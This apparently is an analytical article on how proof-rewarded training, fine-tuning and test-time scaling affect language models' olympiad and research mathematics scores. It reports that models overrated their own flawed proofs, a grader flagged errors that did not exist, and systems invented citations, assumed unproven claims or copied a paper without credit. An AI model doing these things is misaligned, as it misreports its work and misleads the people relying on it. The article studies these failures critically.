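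### What test-time scaling added

SU-01's test-time scaling allows up to ten separate runs at a problem, each with up to 30 rounds of checking and repair. Within a run, a proof must pass five checks in a row to be accepted. On the 2026 USAMO problems, first drafts had a median length of 106,000 tokens and repairs 83,000.

Test-time scaling raised SU-01's score from 77.1% to 91.0% on the basic proofs and from 38.1% to 49.5% on the advanced ones. The 11-point gain on the advanced proofs is almost as large as the 13-point gain from proof-rewarded training. Comparing the model before that training, without test-time scaling, to the finished model with test-time scaling would show a 24-point gain, nearly half of it from extra computation.

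Li and colleagues measured Nemotron-Cascade 2 at 52.9% on IMO-ProofBench. Yang and colleagues report 72.9%, but their figure includes test-time scaling.

With test-time scaling, SU-01's total rose from 21 to 35 marks out of 42 on the 2025 IMO and from 15 to 35 on the 2026 USAMO. A language model graded the direct attempts, whereas three olympiad gold medalists marked each of the proofs written with test-time scaling, and Li and colleagues kept the lowest mark. The change of grader probably did not create the gain, because keeping the lowest of three expert marks is strict, but it makes the size of the gain uncertain.

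### A model trained only on proofs

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model without answer-only questions, then tested both its answers and its proofs. They started with the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Thinking and fine-tuned it on proofs that DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote for about 4,300 olympiad-level problems, one proof per problem.

The next stage was reinforcement learning. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, used it to give each proof from 0 to 7 marks. The model being trained reasoned in stretches. After each stretch, a separate model summarized its progress, and the model being trained continued from the summary.

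| Model after | IMO-AnswerBench | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new training | 55.8% | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.5% | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| Proof-rewarded training | 67.5% | 40.0% | 44.9% |
| The same, with test-time scaling | 76.5% | 56.9% | 62.6% |

ProofBench is the set of contest problems that Ma and colleagues assembled. Gemini 3 Pro graded both proof tests, and the proof scores are averages over three attempts.

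The answer score rose by almost 12 points although training never rewarded right answers, and 10 of those points came from proof-rewarded training. In SU-01, the proof-rewarded stage did not change the answer score. One difference is that SU-01 had just completed a stage of answer-rewarded training, which may already have produced the easier gains. Because the effect of a training stage can depend on the stages before it, a 10-point gain in answer score from proof rewards in one model is not a reliable estimate of the gain in another.

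Some of QED-Nano's gain may also come from finishing more of its attempts. None of its fine-tuning examples exceeded 45,000 tokens, but after fine-tuning the model often wrote hundreds of thousands, repeating itself or wandering until it reached the token limit. Early in reinforcement learning, about 60% of its attempts overran the limit. Training then shortened the attempts, which could raise the answer score by itself. But most of the longest attempts failed, and many of those would have failed even without a limit.

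After fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised the ProofBench score by 11.6 points but the IMO-ProofBench score by only 0.5. The choice of problems could account for the difference. In a related set of runs, Qu and colleagues put the standard error of a ProofBench score over 75 problems at about 0.35 marks out of 7, or 5 points. The standard error of a 40% score on the 60 problems of IMO-ProofBench could be as high as 6 points. If the scores before and after reinforcement learning are treated as independent, the difference between the two gains then has a standard error of about 11 points, as large as the difference itself.

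If the difference is real, the marking may explain it. Qu and colleagues based their training reward on Ma and colleagues' methods and adapted the grading instructions from that work, so the reward resembled ProofBench's marking more than IMO-ProofBench's. The model may have become better at earning partial credit under detailed marking schemes, which would help less on a test that gives few marks for an unfinished proof.

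Qu and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on the original Qwen model without fine-tuning it first, and scores rose noticeably on both proof tests. Proof rewards can therefore improve results on IMO-ProofBench. Fine-tuning may already have produced the gains that the rewards would otherwise have produced on that benchmark.

### When more checking lowers the answer score

Extra computation can also move answer and proof scores in opposite directions without any change to the model. Qu and colleagues tried several forms of test-time scaling on QED-Nano. One, borrowed from DeepSeekMath-V2, repeatedly writes proofs, grades them and revises the best. It raised the IMO-ProofBench score from 40.0% to 54.0%, using about 17 times as many tokens, but lowered the answer score from 66.3% to 58.3%.

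Qu and colleagues explain that right answers often come from solutions that skip details or make a reasonable simplifying assumption. The checker rejects these solutions, and the ones that replace them look more rigorous but are sometimes wrong. The same procedure raised GPT-OSS-20B's answer score from 61.5% to 69.8%, so whether it does harm depends on the model. For their main results, they chose a method that combines several earlier attempts into new ones, which raised both answer and proof scores.

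Proof training can also lower the answer score. Nous Research's *Nomos 1* is a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking specialized for solving problems and writing proofs. Qu and colleagues found that it scored higher than the original model on IMO-ProofBench (40.3% against 27.6%) but lower on IMO-AnswerBench (49.0% against 67.0%). On ProofBench it led by only 2 points. The 18-point fall on IMO-AnswerBench's 400 questions is too large to be chance, but Nous Research released the model without a detailed account of its training, so the cause could be lost ability, skipped steps, or a habit of writing proofs in which the checker cannot find the answer.

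### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the value of an honest self-assessment

The two remaining programs tested proofs only. DeepSeekMath-V2, which served as SU-01's grader and QED-Nano's teacher, is also a model that writes proofs. Shao and colleagues noticed that when they asked a model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even if a separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore made the assessment part of the reward:

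*R* = 0.76 *R*_proof + 0.24 *R*_assessment.

*R*_proof is the grader's score for the proof: 0, 0.5 or 1. *R*_assessment is high when the model's own score for its proof matches the grader's and the faults it reports are real. The whole reward is zero if the output has the wrong format. A model that gives its own fatally flawed proof full marks gets a total reward of 0, while one that scores it 0 and correctly explains the flaw gets 0.24. A rigorous proof with an accurate assessment gets 1.

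The grader needed a similar correction. At first its reward depended only on whether its score agreed with an expert's, so it could be rewarded for marking down a bad proof over errors the proof did not contain. Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the reported errors were real and included its verdict in the grader's reward. The quality of the grader's reports, as measured by that checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores were no less accurate.

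DeepSeekMath-V2 used a very large search to solve five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and score 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Experts assessed these proofs. The search started with 64 drafts of each proof, checked each draft 64 times and ran for up to 16 rounds, so the scores reflect the combined effect of training and search. In a comparison without repeated refinement, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on an in-house set of 91 problems, but the grader that had supplied its training reward also judged these proofs.

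*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives IMO-AnswerBench scores of 78.3% for the standard model and 84.5% for Speciale, whose training included proof rewards in the style of DeepSeekMath-V2. But Speciale also used about 45,000 tokens per answer, compared with 27,000 for the standard model, because the developers trained the standard model with stricter length limits. The 6-point difference could come from the proof rewards, the extra tokens or both.

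### Two ways to train the same model

SU-01 and QED-Nano each went through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) instead applied the two methods to separate copies of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. They fine-tuned one copy on about 415,000 examples generated by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, more than half of which show how to check a proof. They trained the other with reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems, using proof rewards modeled on those of DeepSeekMath-V2 but without the self-assessment component.

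They tested both copies and the original on 30 problems, 20 of them newly written. Each model wrote proofs, checked them and revised them for up to eight rounds. Three models from other developers then graded the results out of 210 marks.

| What counts | Original | Fine-tuned | Proof-rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs that the model itself accepted in round one | 34 | 70 | 47 |
| The chosen proof of every problem, after all rounds | 162 | 165 | 180 |

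The fine-tuned copy had twice the original's marks in the first round, but repeated checking and revision removed almost all of that advantage, and it ended only 3 marks ahead. A developer who expects to use a lot of test-time scaling would choose the proof-rewarded copy, and one who can run only a single round might choose the other.

Even the first-round order depends on the checker. In a separate run with more varied prompts, Moshkov and colleagues used the proof-rewarded copy to check all the models' first-round proofs. Among the proofs it accepted, its own earned 87 marks and those from the fine-tuned copy earned 68. The earlier lead of 70 to 47 may depend a good deal on which proofs each model accepted.

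That run also helps separate the effect of training from the effect of extra computation. For the same number of attempts, the original used about 0.3 billion tokens, the proof-rewarded copy 0.76 billion and the fine-tuned copy 1.6 billion, so training had made the attempts much longer. But more computation did not make up for the difference in training. Doubling the proof-rewarded copy's attempts from 128 to 256 per problem raised the marks for its best-ranked proofs from 135 to 139, while spending a similar number of tokens on 64 attempts by the fine-tuned copy raised them to 159. The fine-tuned copy solved some problems that the proof-rewarded copy almost never solved.

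All three models worked together at the 2026 IMO, and the official graders gave their proofs 30 marks out of 42, one above the cutoff for a gold medal. The system's own estimate was about 32, because it had given too much credit to its proofs of Problems 3 and 6. The independent jury of models also gave those proofs too much credit, which limits how far a difference of a few marks between the training methods can be trusted.

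### How firmly the stages explain the gains

SU-01's full training program raised its IMO-ProofBench score from 20.0% to 57.6%. With 60 problems, the unpaired standard error of that gain is about 8 points at most, so luck in the choice of problems cannot explain it. The gains from individual stages are less certain. The last stage raised the score on the 30 advanced problems by 12.9 points, with an unpaired standard error of up to about 12 points.

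Pairing would help, but how much depends on the results for each problem. The gain amounts to 27 marks. If four problems went from 0 to 7 and one lost a mark, the standard error would be 6.4 points, and the gain would only just be significant. If six problems gained 7 marks, two lost 7 and one lost a single mark, the standard error would be 9.3 points, and the gain could easily be luck. These calculations also treat the model as fixed, although another training run with the same settings could end up somewhat better or worse.

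Another concern is that the models used for training and grading are related. SU-01's teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, was trained with rewards like those of DeepSeekMath-V2, which then graded SU-01's proofs in training. Fine-tuning may have taught SU-01 to write in a style that DeepSeekMath-V2 scores highly. The test grader came from Google, so the gains are less likely to come only from matching the style that DeepSeek's models reward. For QED-Nano, training and testing were less separate. Gemini 3 Pro wrote its marking schemes and graded its tests, and Qu and colleagues chose the training grader partly for its agreement with Gemini 3 Pro.

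Low starting scores on proofs could also reflect poor write-ups, since supplying one missing justification can raise a proof from 1 mark to 6 on IMO-ProofBench. Fine-tuning probably teaches models to explain their proofs better, but that isn't all it teaches. An experienced evaluator on the QED-Nano team read proofs by the original Qwen model and found obvious flaws, such as circular reasoning, that fuller explanations would not fix. The evaluator found QED-Nano's proofs better structured and mostly agreed with the automatic grader, though the grader was sometimes slightly more generous. The main disagreement was over a geometry proof full of calculations, which the evaluator rejected because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps.

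### Runs that would separate the explanations

The most useful experiment on SU-01's last stage would start from the model after answer-rewarded training and give one copy 104 more steps of answer rewards and another copy 104 steps of proof rewards. Both copies would need the same problems with checkable answers, the same repair exercises and the same reuse of rare successes. The actual last stage changed all of these along with the reward, and any of them could have raised the advanced score.

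*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports a similar experiment with other models, comparing training that rewards right answers with training that rewards reasoning according to a marking scheme. The models rewarded for their reasoning did better at every number of attempts, and their lead was larger when a solution also had to pass a check of its reasoning. This supports the idea that SU-01's proof rewards contributed to its gains, and suggests that the benefit may extend beyond proofs.

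*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) found on logic problems that changing the reward can affect answers less consistently than reasoning. One component of its training method makes individual steps more valid, and another discourages steps irrelevant to the answer. When the researchers removed one component at a time, keeping the first always gave more valid steps than keeping the second, but which version gave more right answers depended on the model. The paper suggests that weaker models gain more from valid steps and stronger ones from avoiding irrelevant steps. An experiment on SU-01 alone would therefore not establish how changing the reward affects other models.

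A developer could test whether answer rewards alone improve proofs by applying them directly to P1 and comparing the result with the run that had fine-tuning first. If proof scores rose only in the run with fine-tuning, the effect of answer rewards on proofs would depend on the model having already learned to write them. Reporting scores at several fixed length limits would show how much of either gain came from longer outputs.

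The write-up explanation can be tested without new training. A separate model could expand P1's existing proofs, with instructions to spell out every step but add no new ideas. Experts would have to check that it followed these instructions. If the basic score rose from 33.8% to nearly the 57.6% that P1 reached after fine-tuning, most of the gain from fine-tuning would be due to presentation. Repeating the fine-tuning with proofs by a model unrelated to DeepSeek would test the teacher's influence.

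A developer should also apply the same test-time scaling to the model from before each training stage. SU-01's last stage included practice in repairing failed proofs, which the model also does during test-time scaling, so a score for a single draft may miss part of the benefit. Qu and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared two versions of their model, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained to continue from summaries. The two did about equally well in a single stretch of reasoning, but the second did better once both could continue from summaries.

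All of these comparisons need more than 30 hard problems. Moshkov and colleagues have released 200 new olympiad-level problems. On a set of that size, the unpaired standard error of a rise from 25% to 38% would be less than 5 percentage points.

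## Research problems as tests

More olympiad problems would make those comparisons more precise but would still test only olympiad mathematics. The fourth premise is that a gain from training carries over to other kinds of problems. Research mathematics is a demanding test of this premise, because its proofs draw on specialist papers that olympiad contestants never need.

### How First Proof runs its tests

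First Proof, a project that collects results its contributors have proved but not yet published, ran graded tests in June and October 2026. In an earlier, informal round in February, the organizers posted ten problems, let anyone work on them for a week, and did not grade the attempts.

For the June test, each contributor supplied a proof of at most eight pages, and another expert checked it. Contributors also tried their problems on several strong models, with a 30-minute limit, through a service that kept no data. The organizers dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a paper in a search from which the answer quickly followed. According to the organizers' report, *First Proof, Second Batch*, none of the models solved any of the ten final problems.

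The organizers then ran every system themselves. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt at all ten problems, with no human help, though it could fetch papers from the internet. A system could be a single model or a harness, which is software that calls one or more models many times to break up a problem, check drafts and repair them. Every model had to be available to the public.

Thirty mathematicians refereed the June solutions. Two or three read each solution, under a code name such as Ocelot or Badger. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Referees who were unsure whether an error was minor had to ask whether they would trust a specialist to fix it without anyone reviewing the fix. A correct and comprehensible proof passed even if its writing or citations were poor.

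### Scores and costs

Two entrants took part in both tests, each with newer models the second time.

| Entrant | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model without an outside harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro: 5 of 10, $117 | GPT-6 Astra: 7 of 10, $36 |
| ProofCouncil, an academic harness | Mainly GPT-5.5 Pro: 7 of 10, $3,186 | GPT-6 Astra and others: 9 of 10, $1,888 |

Press reports differ on ProofCouncil's June score. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, gives six. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives six or seven because some solutions were on the borderline of passing. The organizers' count is seven. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June, which puts their June scores at seven and five. Between them, the systems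 solved seven different June problems, so ProofCouncil must have solved all seven.

Three other systems took the October test. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that MerLean, another academic harness, solved four problems and Anthropic's Siege solved three. Humanize, a harness for the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none, and the referees found major errors in every one of its solutions. Its run cost about $2,000.

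The editors gave each solution a single verdict in June, but in October referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). The table's scores count only correctness. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions also received a negative average score for exposition. A mathematician who wanted publishable proofs would therefore accept fewer than nine.

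### What the successful proofs drew on

Richard Schwartz contributed a June problem related to his recent theorem that a paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this for almost 50 years, and Schwartz worked on it intermittently for about four. His new problem asks for the same bound for surfaces built from triangles whose sides may change length, so a solver cannot simply quote the theorem. Three systems solved it by translating his published proof to this setting. ProofCouncil's solution followed parts of the paper line by line, down to the labels, without citing it, but passed because the mathematics was right.

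Larry Guth's problem, about maps between four-dimensional boxes, had taken him about two weeks at a third of his working time, but no system made substantial progress on it. So the time a person needed was a poor guide to what the systems could do. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from published work.

This complicates the fourth premise. A system can do better on research problems by getting better at finding and adapting published proofs, a skill that olympiads barely test. But adaptation does not explain every success. One system solved a problem on random differential equations with an approach that differed from the contributors' and impressed the referees.

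A passing solution could also prove something different from the human one. Another June problem involves several independent events, each with probability *p*, and weights for them that add up to 1. The task is to find the values of *p* for which the total weight of the events that happen is always at least *p* with probability at least *p*. The contributors had proved that this holds when *p* is at most 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for *p* = 1/*k* for every positive whole number *k*, and for *p* = 2/*k* when *k* is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The 2/*k* result appears to be new, and all three referees recommended only minor revisions. Neither proof settles the whole question, and an answer key would have helped little in comparing them.

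### Why two more problems do not measure training

Ten problems are too few to establish that either entrant improved. ProofCouncil's two scores could easily come from one unchanged system, since a system that solves 80% of such problems on average would get seven or fewer out of ten about 32% of the time, and nine or more about 38% of the time.

The problems also changed. Human proofs in October could run to 12 pages instead of eight, which might have made the problems harder. But the June organizers had tried their problems on models close to the ones they later tested, including GPT-5.5, and kept only those that these models failed. This kind of filter lowers the scores of the models it uses and their close relatives. It may lower a later generation's scores less, so a newer model can gain some ground because the problems weren't selected for its failures.

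October's scoring rules discouraged guessing. Correctness was scored from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct, and an unanswered problem scored zero. Siege withheld five of its ten solutions, so its three successes came from five submissions. Under the June rules, it would have lost nothing by submitting all ten. A technical fault left ProofCouncil without a solution to one of the June problems, so one of its two extra successes may have come from a run without faults.

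The October results also show how much a harness can matter. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems on its own, nine with the ProofCouncil harness and four with MerLean. ProofCouncil cost 52 times as much as Astra alone. If it solved the same seven problems as Astra and two more, the difference could still be luck, because when two equally good systems differ on two problems, the same system solves both half the time.

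Even if newer models caused the whole rise, we could not tell from the scores which part of their development produced it. Howlett describes ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as several models in one opaque framework, so even the OpenAI entry that used no outside harness included some test-time scaling.

Luck is a much less likely explanation for Humanize's zero. If Humanize were as good as GPT-6 Astra, a gap of seven problems to none would occur less than 2% of the time. The referees judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof contrasts this with Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate that open-weight models trailed by about four months across general benchmarks. Progress on those benchmarks may therefore carry over only partly to research. But the organizers did not test Kimi K3 without Humanize, and MerLean's score suggests that a harness can make a model do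 worse.

### How research proofs fail

*IMProofBench* (2025), from the group that later built ProofCouncil, grades each research problem in two ways. The model first writes a proof, with access to Python, mathematical software and web search, and the problem's author marks it from 0 to 3 and records the kinds of error. The model then answers related questions, and a program checks those answers against a key. If a model gets the related answers right but earns a low mark for the proof, the evaluator can see the gap between its answers and its arguments on a single problem. GPT-5 did best of the ten models tested in 2025, completely solving 22% of the problems, though that figure is now mainly of historical interest.

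*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) sorts failures from First Proof's February round into four types, using notes by the mathematicians who set the problems.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Inventing a source or result | Several attempts cited lemmas that do not exist in the papers named |
| Assuming the hard part ("premise smuggling") | A model called a false claim a "fundamental result" and correctly deduced a wrong answer from it |
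| Solving an easier problem | A model built a random process using exactly the information that the problem had ruled out |
| Not checking that the parts fit together | A model smoothed a surface near each corner but did not check that the smoothed pieces agreed where they overlapped |

They then examined eight new proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model than those First Proof had tested. All eight were wrong, and each relied on an important unjustified claim, though none had a confirmed invented citation. A tool that looks for phrases such as "standard argument" and uses a language model to judge them caught the problem in four of the proofs. It missed cases where the model had applied a real theorem whose conditions did not hold. Since every proof had an unjustified claim, the trial could not show how often the tool would wrongly flag a sound proof.

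Stronger systems made similar mistakes in June. For the problem about weighted events, the solution from UCLA's harness relied on two lemmas that it attributed to published work. Neither seems to appear in the cited sources, and the referees found a counterexample to one. More generally, the referees saw solutions that covered routine steps carefully and rushed through the hardest ones.

Most olympiad proofs need only well-known results, so graders seldom have to check whether a theorem from a specialist paper exists and applies. A model could therefore learn to write rigorous olympiad proofs and score well on IMO-ProofBench, yet still cite theorems that don't exist or don't apply when it works on research problems.

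### SU-01 before and after training

First Proof tests finished public systems. FrontierScience can test the fourth premise more directly, because Li and colleagues ran it on both SU-01 and the model they started from. The benchmark includes chemistry and biology, which SU-01's reinforcement learning left out.

*FrontierScience* (2026) describes two sets of problems. International olympiad medalists wrote the Olympiad set, aiming for questions that the strongest models of the time would get wrong, and the final answers are easy to check. The Research set consists of pieces of doctoral-level research, and a grader scores each one with a rubric that splits a good answer into small components. According to a comparison of benchmarks in *FrontierPhysics* (2026), the 60 research tasks come from their contributors' own work, and the grading does not cover a literature review or a written paper.

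| | Starting model | SU-01 |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad part | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Research part | 3.3% | 11.7% |

The rise in the Research score is encouraging but not conclusive. The score more than tripled, but on 60 tasks that means going from two successes to seven. At best, SU-01 kept both original successes and added five. Five changes in the same direction just miss the usual 5% threshold, as they would on the AIME. If SU-01 lost one of the two and gained six, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

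The Olympiad gain is also uncertain. The reported scores are consistent with a set of 100 questions, with 50 in physics, 40 in chemistry and 10 in biology. On a set of that size, the unpaired standard error of a 7-point gain is up to 7 points. Comparing the results question by question would reduce this error, but we can't calculate by how much from the totals alone.

The subject scores provide little evidence of a general gain in scientific reasoning. On the Olympiad part, chemistry accounted for more than two-thirds of the rise, and biology fell slightly. On the Research part, chemistry stayed at two successes out of 20, while physics rose from none to two and biology from none to three. One might expect a broad improvement in chemistry to raise its scores on both parts. With so few tasks, luck could have produced either pattern.

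Li and colleagues call the Research result early evidence that research-level reasoning transfers to new subjects. They also note that SU-01 scored highest among models of similar size, though it led Nemotron-Cascade 2 by only one task. The scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks, so each task appears to have been graded pass or fail. If so, a model that went from meeting a fifth of a task's rubric to falling just below the passing mark would show no gain on that task.

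Two larger models in the same table do differ clearly. GPT-5.5 solved 22 of the 60 research tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved eight, although their scores on IMO-ProofBench were close (80.7% and 72.6%). Models with similar scores on olympiad proofs can therefore differ widely on research tasks. But some of this gap may come from knowledge of chemistry and biology, which olympiad mathematics does not test.

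### Work without a precise question

First Proof and FrontierScience both give the model a question someone else chose, though much of research is deciding what to ask and which results matter. First Proof describes finding good conjectures and definitions as at least as important as proof, but offers no concrete proposal for testing that ability.

Epoch AI tested six models on some of this less structured work in October 2026, using 11 of its own staff's tasks, according to its newsletter. The tasks included designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short research articles. Staff judged the results by the standard they expect of human colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65% on the rubric.

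A month later, Hong (2026) tested newer versions of both models, along with four others, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard for an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

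METR, which evaluates AI models, also found that models were weak at work that calls for judgment. It asked them to design new evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) are more positive about the trend. They report that models are getting better at hard-to-score tasks as well as at ones with checkable answers.

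In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their main evidence is a first test in which agents built on leading models carried out AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers they produced.

All three groups agree that models do much worse, by the standards of professionals, on open-ended work than on tasks with checkable answers. They disagree about whether the gap is growing, and the evidence for growth is weak. One round of rejected papers shows that performance was low but cannot show a trend. METR found improvement on both kinds of task. Epoch AI's top score rose from 65% to 82% in a month, which looks more like a narrowing gap, though OpenAI's entry did not improve and the two rounds may not be fully comparable. The scales also differ. The length of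 task that a model can complete may double repeatedly, but a rubric score cannot exceed 100%, so subtracting one from the other cannot show whether the gap has grown.

First Proof does not fit neatly on either side of this divide. No program can check its prose proofs, and experts have to travel to a meeting to grade them, yet ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems. Designing a useful evaluation is also hard to grade, but the request does not include an exact description of a good result. The weakness that Epoch AI and METR found may depend more on how precisely someone has stated the task than on whether a program can mark it. This matters for training because developers can already train models on work that only a judge can mark, as proof rewards show, but a rubric for a good research idea is probably harder to write than one for a proof.

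### Crediting a training step

For someone who wants to use these systems, a research test is informative even without an explanation of how training produced the result. A mathematician with an unproved lemma can learn from the October test that a public system proved nine of ten such results in a day for less than $2,000, and that an expert will have to find the wrong one and check the citations in the rest. The mathematician could not infer either fact from an AMO-Bench score.

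To credit a gain to a particular training step, a developer would need to run the models from before and after that step on the same problems, with the same harness and budget. First Proof tests only public models, so its rules exclude unreleased checkpoints. The developer could organize a private test, but grading would take a lot of expert time. Testing SU-01's starting model and the versions after each of its three training stages on ten problems would produce 40 solutions. In June, 30 specialists refereed about that many.

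Ten problems would still be too few. If the two versions of the model were tested on separate sets of problems, each set would need about 60 problems to give a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 90%. Testing both versions on the same problems would reduce that number, but detecting smaller gains would require more.

The test also cannot distinguish between versions of a small model if they all score zero, as Humanize did. Partial credit would help, but the result would then depend more on how graders value unfinished arguments.

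A developer also cannot keep reusing First Proof's problems, because the organizers publish them with their solutions. The next batch is due in January 2027.
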